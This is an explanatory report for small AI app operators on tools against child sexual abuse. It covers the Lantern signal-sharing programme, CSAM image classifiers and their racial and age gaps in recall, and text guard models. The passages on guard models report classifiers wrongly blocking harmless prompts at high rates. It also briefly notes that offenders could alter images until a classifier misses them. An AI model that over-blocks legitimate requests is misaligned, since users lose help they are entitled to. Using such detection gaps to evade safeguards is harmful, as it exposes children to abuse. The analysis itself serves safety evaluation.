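Only technology companies and financial institutions can join Lantern, so police forces, governments, charities and researchers have no direct access. Banks and payment companies can receive signals but not send them. Participants must restrict signals to particular staff and delete them when a retention period ends. If the suspected offender is a child, the company is expected to take extra care and send the signal only to the service directly involved. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* also recommended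 blocking bulk downloads of signals.

### What the 2025 figures show

By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled in Lantern, and 15 of them had shared signals that year. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, the signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. These figures exclude any action the senders had already taken on their own services.

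| Type of signal | Shared in 2024 | Shared in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 |
| Account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 |

The total more than tripled, but account information, the type that would help most against a user who moves between AI services, fell by 87%. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse this decline, though part of it may be deliberate, since in 2024 the programme began to favour smaller, better-checked uploads, partly to protect privacy. Action against accounts also fell, from 102,082 to 31,504, even though 26 companies reported their results for 2025, up from 10 the year before.

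The 2025 figures come to about eight actions for every 100 signals, but one signal can lead to thousands of actions or none, so the ratio doesn't show how many signals were accurate. During the pilot, the file-storage company MEGA shared web addresses that it had removed for child-safety violations. Meta (2023) reports that its investigators started from those addresses and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. But the hash of a real abuse picture leads to no action if nobody uploads that picture to another participant's service. Companies also report results voluntarily, and the totals leave out accounts that the recipient had already closed.

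A small trial in 2024 gives a better idea of how useful account signals can be. One company noticed offenders repeatedly opening new accounts, posting CSAM and telling people to contact them under particular usernames on another service. It sent the usernames to that service, which investigated and took action on 73.5% of them. Some of the remaining 26.5% may have belonged to offenders who had done nothing that the second company could see. The Tech Coalition didn't publish the number of usernames or name the companies.

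The strongest evidence from 2025 for sharing account details comes from a case that began when police sent Meta a request about a man who was distributing original abuse material. Meta's investigators found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. They reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 linked accounts it suspected of buying or selling CSAM. It closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them to the authorities. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. The police later confirmed that Meta's information contributed to an investigation that led to multiple arrests.

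A payment company working alone would find payments for abuse material hard to detect, because they can look like any other transfer. AI companies have the same problem with politely worded sextortion scripts, which can look harmless until another company reports that the same user is threatening children.

These cases come from the organisation that runs Lantern, which presumably chose its best ones. They show that signals can lead to arrests, but not how often that happens.

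### Which AI companies take part?

Meta and Microsoft, which develop AI models, were already taking part in 2025. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had begun participating, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Adobe, which sells an image generator, and Quora, which runs a chatbot service, had enrolled by the end of 2025 but weren't yet contributing regularly.

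Until recently, Lantern carried few warnings from AI services. Participants shared 5,641 signals about AI-related material in 2025, up from 327 in 2024, but all of them came from social media companies and all were web addresses. The most common were links to nudify apps, which help social networks block advertisements for the apps but don't help a company running an image generator learn whom another has banned. The Tech Coalition said it would recruit more AI companies in 2026 and set up a group for them to decide which signals to exchange. OpenAI could add a lot because it sees prompts and accounts that social networks never see.

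### What would a small company need to join?

Lantern is free, and a company doesn't have to join the Tech Coalition or employ an engineer to use it. In 2025, 22 participants used its web interface and only five connected their own software.

The other conditions are much harder for a small company. An applicant needs published rules against child exploitation, a privacy policy that covers sharing information for safety, and a way to report to NCMEC. It also needs an appeals process, procedures for handling signals, and a qualified team to review them by hand. It then signs a legal agreement with the other participants and completes training and a compliance review every year. One participant couldn't meet the compliance requirements in 2024 and had to leave.

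A three-person company could write the policies and use free software for the reports, such as Coop, which handles review and reporting to NCMEC (ROOST, *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026). But the requirement for a team excludes small deployers almost by definition. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that some applicants lack the necessary people or procedures, and encourages them to reapply later.

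Small apps might be able to rely on an outside vendor instead of hiring their own investigators. One vendor could employ investigators for 50 apps. In its 2024 report, the Tech Coalition said it was considering whether to let some vendors help participants use Lantern, but it didn't mention the idea in its next report.

A small company might also get little from joining. An app with 5,000 users could easily go a year without matching any of their email addresses to the 6,941 pieces of account information shared in 2025. Many of those entries are usernames on other services, which the app couldn't look up. Reviewing the occasional match would take little time, but the company would still have to meet the entry conditions and do the annual training. Meta gets far more from the same list because it has billions of accounts.

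### Warnings about other kinds of misuse

Lantern covers sextortion when the victim is a child, but not when the same offender uses the same chatbot to extort adults. AI companies seem to have nothing as developed for warning one another about fraud, harassment or fake nudes of adults.

The closest equivalent to a shared warning system protects the AI companies themselves and doesn't alert small deployers to scammers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attempts to copy their models by training competing ones on their output. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that they do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft. Their cooperation suggests that even fierce competitors can share information when they are the victims.

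OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about misuse they have stopped. A founder could read how a group of scammers divided up its requests, then add a rule to catch that pattern. But the reports are more useful for learning about methods than for recognizing a particular new customer as an abuser, and somebody has to find time to read them.

Shared templates could improve what companies tell the authorities about AI abuse. A Tech Coalition working group that included leading AI companies wrote one for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC. It has fields for the prompt, the output and whether the material has spread to other services. This would help because companies tick the "Generative AI" box for very different reasons. A second template is for abuse images that a company produces while testing its own model's safeguards. It explains that the report comes from a test and has no ordinary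 suspect or victim, so that police don't search for one.

The Tech Coalition publishes some of its working groups' material, but it hasn't said whether that includes these templates. Small deployers may benefit even without the templates, because NCMEC is using the work to inform changes to the CyberTipline. If the reporting form has separate fields for the prompt and the output, a founder filing a first report can see what to include.

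### Bans that follow a person between services

An innocent person could lose several accounts because of a wrong account signal, whereas a wrong entry in a hash list blocks a picture. Suppose a company mistakes a mother's photo of her child at the beach for abuse and shares her email address through Lantern. Companies that follow Lantern's rules will review her account, find nothing and leave it alone. But a company that is short of time might ban her without checking, and she may never learn why.

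BSR warned that users could lose accounts without notice because of something they did on another service, and might have no effective way to appeal. Participants must offer appeals and withdraw signals that no longer apply. But only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so the mother would have to get the first company to correct its mistake, and she might not know it had shared anything. Losing a payment account could also harm her more than losing a chatbot account, since she might need the payment account to receive wages or pay rent.

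There is no good evidence of how often this happens. The Tech Coalition counts actions taken, but doesn't publish the number of successful appeals or reversed bans. Companies removed 453 pieces of account information from Lantern in 2025, but some were removed only because their retention period had ended.

Privacy law limits what companies can share. An email address linked to an accusation of child abuse is very sensitive personal data, and European law has particularly strict rules for data about criminal offences. Lantern requires each company to have a legal basis for sharing data and to follow its own published terms and privacy policy when it does. A small deployer that copied its privacy policy from a template would probably have to rewrite it and pay a lawyer to check it.

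An agreement among competitors to turn away the same customer can be illegal under competition law. Lantern requires each company to make its own decision, which reduces both this risk and the risk to innocent users. A shared blacklist that all participants had to enforce would be much harder to defend on either ground.

That rule also makes Lantern unusable for a company with no investigator. The Tech Coalition could open the programme to small deployers by letting software ban anyone whose address appeared in it, as a mail server refuses an address on a blocklist. But then nobody would check whether the accusation was true, and one company's mistake could get a person banned from hundreds of apps. BSR identified a milder version of this problem even under the present rules, warning that smaller participants might rely on Lantern as their only defence and miss abuse specific to their own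 service.

Small deployers can benefit more safely through a company that has investigators. If OpenAI learns from Lantern that offenders are using a particular code word or prompt, it can look for that text in requests from every app built on its models, including apps whose owners have never heard of Lantern. This would work less well for account signals, because the safety identifiers that apps send to OpenAI are scrambled codes that OpenAI probably couldn't match to an email address. A deployer running an open-weight model on its own server wouldn't benefit.

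## Can a small deployer rely on a free classifier for unseen abuse images?

An image app needs a classifier to catch newly made abuse pictures because they aren't on any hash list. Until recently, small companies had few classifiers to choose from and almost no way to find out how well they worked. Since November 2026, they have been able to apply for a free one with published test results. Those results suggest that the tool is worth installing, but that a person still has to check what it flags.

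### Training on images that are illegal to hold

A developer normally builds an image classifier by collecting and labelling thousands of examples, then training a model to give high scores to one kind and low scores to the other. Collecting CSAM is a crime in most countries, so the developer has to work with an organisation that holds such images lawfully and train the model under that organisation's controls.

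OpenAI's partnership with NCMEC let it train and test its classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, according to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). Resolver, which sells a competing classifier, advertises its direct access to a curated image collection.

Training also requires harmless pictures, especially ones that resemble abuse, such as family beach photos, medical images and lawful pornography with young-looking adults. A model trained only on abuse images and landscapes might learn to flag bare skin.

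Before setting some of the images aside for testing, the developer has to remove copies, because abuse pictures circulate in many versions. If a cropped version of a training image ended up in the test, the model could classify it correctly by recognising the picture, which wouldn't show that it can classify new ones. OpenAI (2026) covers removing duplicates in its model card, a document explaining how a developer built and tested a model and where the model is weak.

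A company can run the finished classifier without holding the training images. *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier that Hive, a content-moderation vendor, offers with the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. Hive's software turns each picture into an embedding (a list of numbers between 0 and 1), permanently deletes the picture, and scores the embedding. This lets Hive provide the service without storing child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

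The law that restricts training also makes these products hard to check, because outside researchers can't collect test images either. Rodriguez and colleagues say platforms have had to rely on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers". The classifiers' developers also worried that publishing results would attract criticism or legal liability. ROOST has called this a "tragedy of first movers". If a company admitted that its tool missed 15% of abuse images, it would look worse than a competitor that had published nothing.

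### What a small company can get

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to Google's Content Safety API and Thorn's Safer for detecting unseen material. The table also lists OpenAI's own classifier and the two from Hive and Resolver.

| Tool | What it screens | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CSAM Image Classifier | Images | Free to approved organisations |
| Google's Content Safety API | Images and videos | Free to approved organisations |
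| Thorn's Safer | Images, videos and text | Commercial |
| Hive and Thorn's classifier | Images and videos | Commercial |
| Resolver's classifier | Images | Commercial |

Google's tool gives each file a review priority, and a higher priority means the file is more likely to be CSAM. The tool is designed for use by someone who is working through a queue of files.

Commercial tools have some advantages. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* offers a version that a company can host itself, which limits how much data it has to share. To use OpenAI's classifier, the company has to send its users' pictures to OpenAI. But ROOST says classifiers for unseen CSAM have often been prohibitively expensive. ROOST has an interest in saying so because it gives away software, but Thorn's customer list also suggests that price may be a barrier. The customers it displays, such as Vimeo, Slack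 and Stability AI, are much larger than a three-person company.

A founder could easily pick the wrong free tool. OpenAI's free general moderation model checks text and images, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. If an app submits a picture without text, the model returns a score of 0 for that category, whatever the picture shows. A founder who didn't read the documentation might take a long run of zeros as proof that the app had no problem. OpenAI also tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to this model.

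### The classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026

OpenAI announced the new classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026 and published the model card the same day. NCMEC helped to design, train and evaluate the classifier. One of its two signals indicates whether an image may be CSAM, and the other indicates whether that CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has a specific signal for AI-generated CSAM, according to Newsroom America.

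The AI signal is most useful for uploads, since a company that runs an image generator already knows which pictures the generator made. The signal could help the company fill in the "Generative AI" box on a CyberTipline report, a box that companies now use inconsistently. But it only indicates that a picture *may* be AI-generated, so a founder who copied the result straight into a report could mislead the police.

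Adding the classifier to an app takes some work. OpenAI can return scores from its general moderation model along with a chatbot's reply, but not scores from the CSAM classifier, so the app has to send each image in a separate request. A photo-editing app that checks both the original and the edited picture would have to send two.

### Offline tests and live tests

OpenAI tested the classifier in two ways. For the offline evaluation, it ran the classifier on images that people had already labelled. The labels show how many of the images are abusive, so testers can calculate recall. OpenAI reported results for photographs and AI-generated images, and broke the results down by the age, race and sex of the people shown.

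Precision from an offline test is much less informative, because labelled sets usually contain a much higher proportion of abuse than a real service does. On a test set of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless images, a classifier that flags 85% of the abusive ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 850 abusive images and one harmless one, a precision of 99.9%. On a service where one image in 10,000 is abusive, its precision would be about 8%. The model card includes a warning about this difference, which helps a small company that might otherwise expect almost every flag to be right.

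OpenAI ran the live evaluation on images its users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America also reports that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to be abusive, but this is the same result in another form. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, so the share of flagged images that are abusive would rise from 20% to about 38%.

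This helps reviewers because it halves the number of flags they have to check without letting more abuse through. But the comparison doesn't show how much abuse both tools missed. It also doesn't give the actual precision, which could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%.

The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's classifier is better than Thorn's. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that OpenAI was using Thorn's classifier on uploads at the time, but it doesn't establish which tool OpenAI used for the comparison a year later.

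Three outside companies also tried the classifier before its release. The hosting service fal runs image and video models for other developers, invideo AI makes videos from users' instructions, and SafetyKit sells moderation software.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision, for the highest scores only |
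| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall, for one kind of image |

The result from fal is the most useful for a small deployer, because fal works with generated images and its reviewers checked the flagged images. The classifier's precision is high for such a rare kind of abuse. Still, reviewers didn't confirm 28% of its highest-confidence flags. Some of those may have been known CSAM or other sexual material, but a company that automatically banned and reported every user with a high-confidence flag would probably accuse many innocent people.

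An app with a lower base rate of abuse than fal's would also get a lower percentage from the same classifier.

### How much work would it give a team of two?

The error rates in this example are illustrative and are not OpenAI's. Suppose two people run an image app that handles 100,000 images a day, of which 10 are abusive. Their classifier has a recall of 85%, so on average it flags 8.5 of the 10 and misses 1.5. The number of false flags depends on the false-positive rate, the share of the 99,990 harmless images that the classifier wrongly flags.

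| | False-positive rate of 0.1% | False-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images flagged per day | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Harmless images flagged per day | about 100 | about 10 |
| Precision | 8% | 46% |
| Review time at one minute per image | 1 hour 48 minutes | 19 minutes |

Both classifiers would be right about more than 99.8% of harmless images, but they would create very different workloads for two people who also have to build and sell the product. Each person would spend almost an hour a day, including weekends, reviewing flagged images with the worse classifier, compared with about ten minutes with the better one. When one person was on holiday, the other would spend nearly two hours a day with the worse classifier.

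Long runs of false alarms also make reviewers careless. If 11 of every 12 flagged pictures are harmless, a tired, busy reviewer will be tempted to dismiss the harmful one without looking properly.

Fewer false alarms don't reduce the work on real cases. Either classifier finds eight or nine abusive images a day, and each image requires a decision about the account and a report to NCMEC. If a case took 15 minutes, this would add two hours of work a day. A company with that much abuse on its service needs to hire someone, however good its classifier is.

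If a smaller app processed 1,000 images a day with the same share of abuse, the worse classifier would produce about one false flag a day and find an abusive image roughly every 12 days. One person could handle that. A small deployer, such as a three-person app, can therefore tolerate low precision only if it doesn't have a huge audience.

The team can measure the classifier's precision by recording which flags turn out to be right. Measuring recall is much harder. In the example, the roughly 99,900 unflagged images contain 1.5 abusive ones, so the team would have to check about 67,000 of them, on average, to find one that the classifier missed. A small team won't do this, so it has to rely on the developer's figure for recall.

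### The classifier misses some children more often

Overall recall, the share of abusive images that a classifier flags, can hide large differences between groups of children. OpenAI's main abuse signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups OpenAI reported.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that, if the test images are representative, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They also note that the American racial categories in the test don't measure physical appearance, so the result doesn't establish skin tone as the cause. Pictures from a few old cases might share other features, such as poor lighting, which could skew the result if the group contained few images. But a gap of at least 23 percentage points is too large to ignore while OpenAI looks for the cause.

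OpenAI also found that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, who are least able to report abuse. OpenAI hasn't yet tested it on video.

A small deployer can't do much about the images the classifier misses. Human review doesn't help, because the reviewer never sees them. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false flags. The two-person team might accept this if it currently gets 19 flags a day, but probably not if it gets 108. Hash matching can find some of the missed images if they are already on a hash list, which is a good reason to use both tools.

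Switching to another classifier might not help either. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that University of Bristol researchers found existing CSAM detection tools frequently underperform for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other classifiers to have similar biases, but nobody can compare the classifiers because their developers haven't published model cards. A classifier trained on a British police database might do better or worse on particular groups.

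Two of the five people who wrote the article, Camille François and Juliet Shen, are from ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch, so the article's praise for OpenAI's openness is not fully independent. But the article also highlights the least flattering result in the card. OpenAI shouldn't lose customers to a competitor merely because the competitor kept its own results secret.

### Who is allowed to use it?

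OpenAI gives access only to organisations whose applications it approves. According to ROOST, an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and other free tools for unseen CSAM have the same condition.

There are good reasons for this rule. The results from fal show that even high-confidence flags need checking, and an unchecked flag could lead to an innocent person losing their account or being visited by the police. If nobody reports a correct flag, a child in the picture may stay in danger. Vetting also makes it harder for offenders to get the classifier and use it to find pictures it misses.

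But the rule excludes the companies that have the least protection. A hobbyist who runs an open-weight image model for strangers has no upstream provider checking uploads and is unlikely to have a reviewer or a reporting procedure. By contrast, an app built on OpenAI's hosted models gets some help without applying. OpenAI said in 2025 that it notifies developers when it sees their users trying to upload or generate CSAM, and gives them a chance to ban those users.

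The number of companies the rule excludes depends on what counts as a way to review. Lantern requires a qualified team, whereas a founder with a review console might satisfy OpenAI. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides the console and the connection to NCMEC, and OpenAI's classifier has worked with it since launch. ROOST argues that organisations of any size can now detect, review and report CSAM without paying for any part of the process. The software is free, but a company still has to find someone to review the images.

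OpenAI could offer more limited access that lets an app with no reviewer refuse a flagged image but not ban or report anyone because of it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the app would wrongly refuse one harmless picture in 1,000, a minor nuisance for a photo editor's users. Refusing flagged images would stop a hobbyist's server from returning many abusive images that it now returns.

The drawback of limited access is that real cases would go unreported, including some in which the police could have found the child. An offender could also keep altering a picture, unnoticed, until the app accepted it. Limited access would therefore suit generated images better than uploads, because an upload is more likely to be evidence, seen only by the deployer, of a crime against a particular child. Even for generated images, OpenAI would need to know whether a flag creates a legal duty to report.

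### An independent test of the tools

In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent testing of CSAM detection tools. Six days before OpenAI published the card, ROOST announced a study of the tools' accuracy, led by Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote Thorn's survey of AI companies. The study will assess where the tools perform poorly and produce a practical guide to evaluating them.

There is little earlier work of this kind. *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* reports on five prototypes designed for encrypted messaging services. REPHRAIN, a British research centre, assessed them after the government asked for an outside evaluator. This was the first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. But the results are of limited use to someone choosing a classifier for an image generator, because the tools were prototypes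 for private messages.

If the new study ran the main classifiers on the same images, it could show whether the others also miss more images of Black children, and whether any of them recognises AI-generated pictures as reliably as photographs. It could also compare how many beach photos and pictures of young-looking adults each one wrongly flags when all are set to the same recall. A small company can't run such a test itself, because it can't lawfully collect the images.

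The promised guide could show a founder how to estimate the daily number of flags from a published false-positive rate before installing anything, although a company can't learn its own precision from any study.

ROOST isn't fully independent. Google and OpenAI helped found it, and both offer classifiers that the study might test. Portnoff has worked for Thorn, which sells one. The best safeguard would be for ROOST to publish its methods and each product's results by name, even if the developers would rather keep them private.

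## How well do free classifiers judge prompts and replies?

Small deployers have a much wider choice of free classifiers for text than for abuse images. Researchers can lawfully collect threats, scam messages and requests for dangerous instructions, so many groups have built classifiers to detect them and published test results. The same classifier can score very well on one test and poorly on another, so a deployer needs to know what each test measured.

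### Three designs

A hosted moderation service runs on the provider's computers. The deployer sends it a message and gets back a probability for each category, such as harassment or self-harm. Moderation API, a vendor, documents results in this form, and OpenAI's free moderation model also returns a score for each category. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *OpenGuardrails* that OpenAI's service has no sensitivity setting, so a deployer that wants to be stricter has to apply its own cut-offs to the scores.

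A downloadable guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, runs on the deployer's own machine. It labels a prompt, or a prompt and its reply, as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harms. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts 14 harms in Llama Guard's list and four in that of Google's ShieldGemma. To enforce a rule the list doesn't cover, a deployer generally has to retrain the model or find another one.

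A policy-reading model takes as input the deployer's own written rules along with the message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, writes out its reasoning before giving a decision. ROOST praises the model's grasp of different policies in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, but ROOST had worked with OpenAI on the release. Other free models of this type include Zentropi's *CoPE* (2025) and PolicyLM, from the moderation company Musubi. Mistral's Shieldstral also accepts images, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*.

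| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | A message, sent to the service's owner | A score for each category | Usually the service's owner |
| Fixed-list guard model | A prompt, or a prompt and reply | Safe or unsafe, often with a category | The model's developer |
| Policy-reading model | A written policy and a message | A decision or scores, sometimes with reasons | The deployer |

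### One message, two models

Suppose a tutoring site's chatbot tells a 13-year-old, "Don't tell your mum about our chats." An early version of Musubi's model can check this reply in either its fixed-list mode or its custom-policy mode. The thresholds below come from *PolicyLM-1B*, a page about the model by the hosting company Baseten, but the scores are invented.

| | Fixed list | The site's own policy |
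|---|---|---|
| Rule | 23 general hazards, such as violence, threats and fraud | "Secrecy: tells a child to hide a conversation from a parent or teacher" |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Default threshold | 0.46 | 0.115 |
| Result | The site sends the reply | The site blocks the reply |

The sentence has no threatening or sexual words, so a model that checks for general hazards could easily pass it. The site's rule describes exactly what is wrong with the sentence, but the custom mode would also pass the reply if the founder assumed that 0.5 was the natural threshold. Baseten warns that custom-mode scores run low and that a threshold of 0.5 misses too much.

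A written rule also doesn't supply missing context. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) illustrates this with the same sentence, which may be grooming if it comes from an unknown adult but may be about a surprise present if it comes from an older sibling. The chatbot could also have written it as dialogue in a story the student requested, and a classifier that sees only the sentence can't tell these cases apart.

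The founder might add an exception for fiction, but this probably wouldn't work with such a small model. According to Baseten, the model decides mostly from the content and doesn't reliably respond to a change in a single clause of the policy. Its custom policies are more useful for adding a whole category than for making fine distinctions within one.

### Applying a platform's own rules

Most tests report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

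F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 27 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and a tool flags 33 posts, including 18 of those 27. Its precision is 55% (18 of 33), its recall is 67% (18 of 27) and its F1 is 0.60. A perfect tool would have an F1 of 1. Many papers multiply F1 by 100.

Those numbers are close to the best result in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026), a study of the social network Bluesky. The researchers collected 4,000 posts: 1,000 at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled, 1,000 unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two researchers judged each post under Bluesky's labels, and a third settled disagreements. They gave general-purpose models either Bluesky's roughly 3,000-word policy or ten past decisions for each label plus ten safe posts. The table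 shows results on the random posts.

| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | Written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 (open-weight) | Written policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Written policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral | Written policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
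| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The instructions and examples worked about equally well for Gemini, but the examples made each check 2.7 times as expensive and made Gemma more than six times slower. Compared with bare label descriptions, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. A founder with limited time would therefore do better to write out rules and exceptions than to collect old cases.

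The specialised safety models did surprisingly badly. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama 4, the general-purpose model it was built from, and Shieldstral did worse than its base model even though it is meant to read policies. One likely reason is that their developers trained them mainly to screen chatbot prompts and replies, while the test used social media posts. These poor results are therefore a stronger warning for a site that hosts users' posts than for a chatbot.

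Only about 27 of the random posts broke the rules, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is meaningless, and Bluesky's perfect precision is based on about three flagged posts. The gap between Gemini and Llama Guard is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. But even with Gemini, nearly half of the flagged posts broke no rules, far too many for automatic bans.

A second test, PolicyShiftBench, measures whether a model changes its answer when the rules change. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built it from 265 images and 28 policies for their paper *PolicyShiftGuard*. For example, a medical-education site may permit a picture of a naked body that a children's site must block. Besides F1, they calculated a score that gives credit only when a model judges the same image correctly under both policies.

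| Model | F1 | Score for pairs of policies | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 seconds |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 seconds |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 seconds |

GuardReasoner hardly ever changed its answer correctly, even though its F1 looks respectable. The correct answer seems to be "block" for roughly half of the test, and a model that blocked every picture in such a test would have an F1 of about 67. On a service where 1% of pictures broke the rules, the same model would have an F1 of about 2.

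The researchers built the winning model themselves and trained it on pairs of this kind. Its F1 was 86.8 on policies from the families it had trained on, but 67.0 on new ones. A small deployer's own policy would be new to the model, so the lower figure is more relevant.

The two studies show that even good models have difficulty following a written policy. Neither study tested gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE or PolicyLM, so they don't show which of these three free models follows a policy best.

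### Does a classifier need to write out its reasoning?

Some guard models write an explanation before giving a verdict, which might help with difficult cases but takes much more computing. To test whether the explanations improve accuracy, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small language model twice on the same data, once with written reasoning and once with only the final labels. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it.

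Na also trained LeanGuard, a different kind of model that has 395 million parameters and outputs only labels. It averaged 82.9 over public tests of prompts and replies, against 82.05 for GuardReasoner-1B, a reasoning model about three times its size. LeanGuard used about a hundredth of the computation. When Na had a reasoning model regenerate its explanation several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. This suggests the explanation mostly justified a decision the model would have made anyway.

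The result applies to one way of training models to reason, on tests with short inputs and simple labels. LeanGuard judges harm by the definitions in its training data and can't read a new policy. Reasoning may help more when a rule has several conditions. On PolicyShiftBench, a general-purpose Qwen model's paired score rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned first, but the average time per image rose from 0.12 to 13 seconds. Some models, including NVIDIA's policy-reading *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B*, let the deployer choose between a fast mode without reasoning and a slower one with it.

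LeanGuard's average F1 also doesn't show how many harmful items it misses when false alarms must be rare. When Na set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones. The reasoning model caught 10.1% at the same false-alarm rate. LeanGuard is clearly the better of the two for a busy service that can't tolerate many false alarms, but it would still miss more than half of the harmful items in a test like this one.

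### Harmless requests that get blocked

A guard model may block a harmless prompt because of one alarming word. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a programming student who asks how to "kill" a process, which means stopping a computer program. How often such mistakes happen depends heavily on the material being judged.

| Model | Harmless material in the test | Wrongly flagged |
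|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1,805 ordinary and harmful-sounding prompts | 1.8% |
| PGuard, several versions | Prompts from two collections of ordinary use | 3.7% to 5.1% |
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | Bluesky posts by verified organisations | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | English statements that resemble hate speech | 26.2% |
| PolyGuard | English statements that resemble hate speech | 60.7% |

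The figures come from *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), Majumdar and colleagues, and Sabadin and colleagues. They aren't a ranking, because the last two rows use deliberately difficult statements, such as a person quoting a slur in order to object to it. A tutoring site would see few such statements, but a support group for people who face racist abuse might see them every day.

Even the low rates matter on a busy service. If a tutoring site received 10,000 questions a day and wrongly blocked 4% of them, 400 would go unanswered. Some students would rephrase and try again, and others would leave.

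The design or tuning of some models makes this worse. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content. Raising the threshold may help, but it won't make a model better at distinguishing an insult from a complaint about one.

### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues tested five free systems in eleven languages, using hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing and harmless statements that look hateful. Native speakers wrote or checked every statement. The table shows some of the results for two guard models.

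| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models miss hateful statements in Hindi far more often than in any other language, because they flag fewer Hindi statements, hateful or not. This also means fewer false alarms, so a company that counts only false alarms would think the models work best in Hindi.

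A larger model doesn't necessarily fix this. The researchers measured how often each model gave a hateful statement a higher score than a harmless one, which random guessing would do half the time. Across nine of the languages, the average rose from 65% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model to 81% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%.

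These models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate speech statements fall outside their main purpose. Two of the three authors also work for a company that sells safety technology. But tests on more typical prompts gave similar results. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught only 29% of the harmful prompts in one multilingual collection, though 95% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. A founder who checked only the flagged prompts would find few mistakes and might conclude that the tool worked well.

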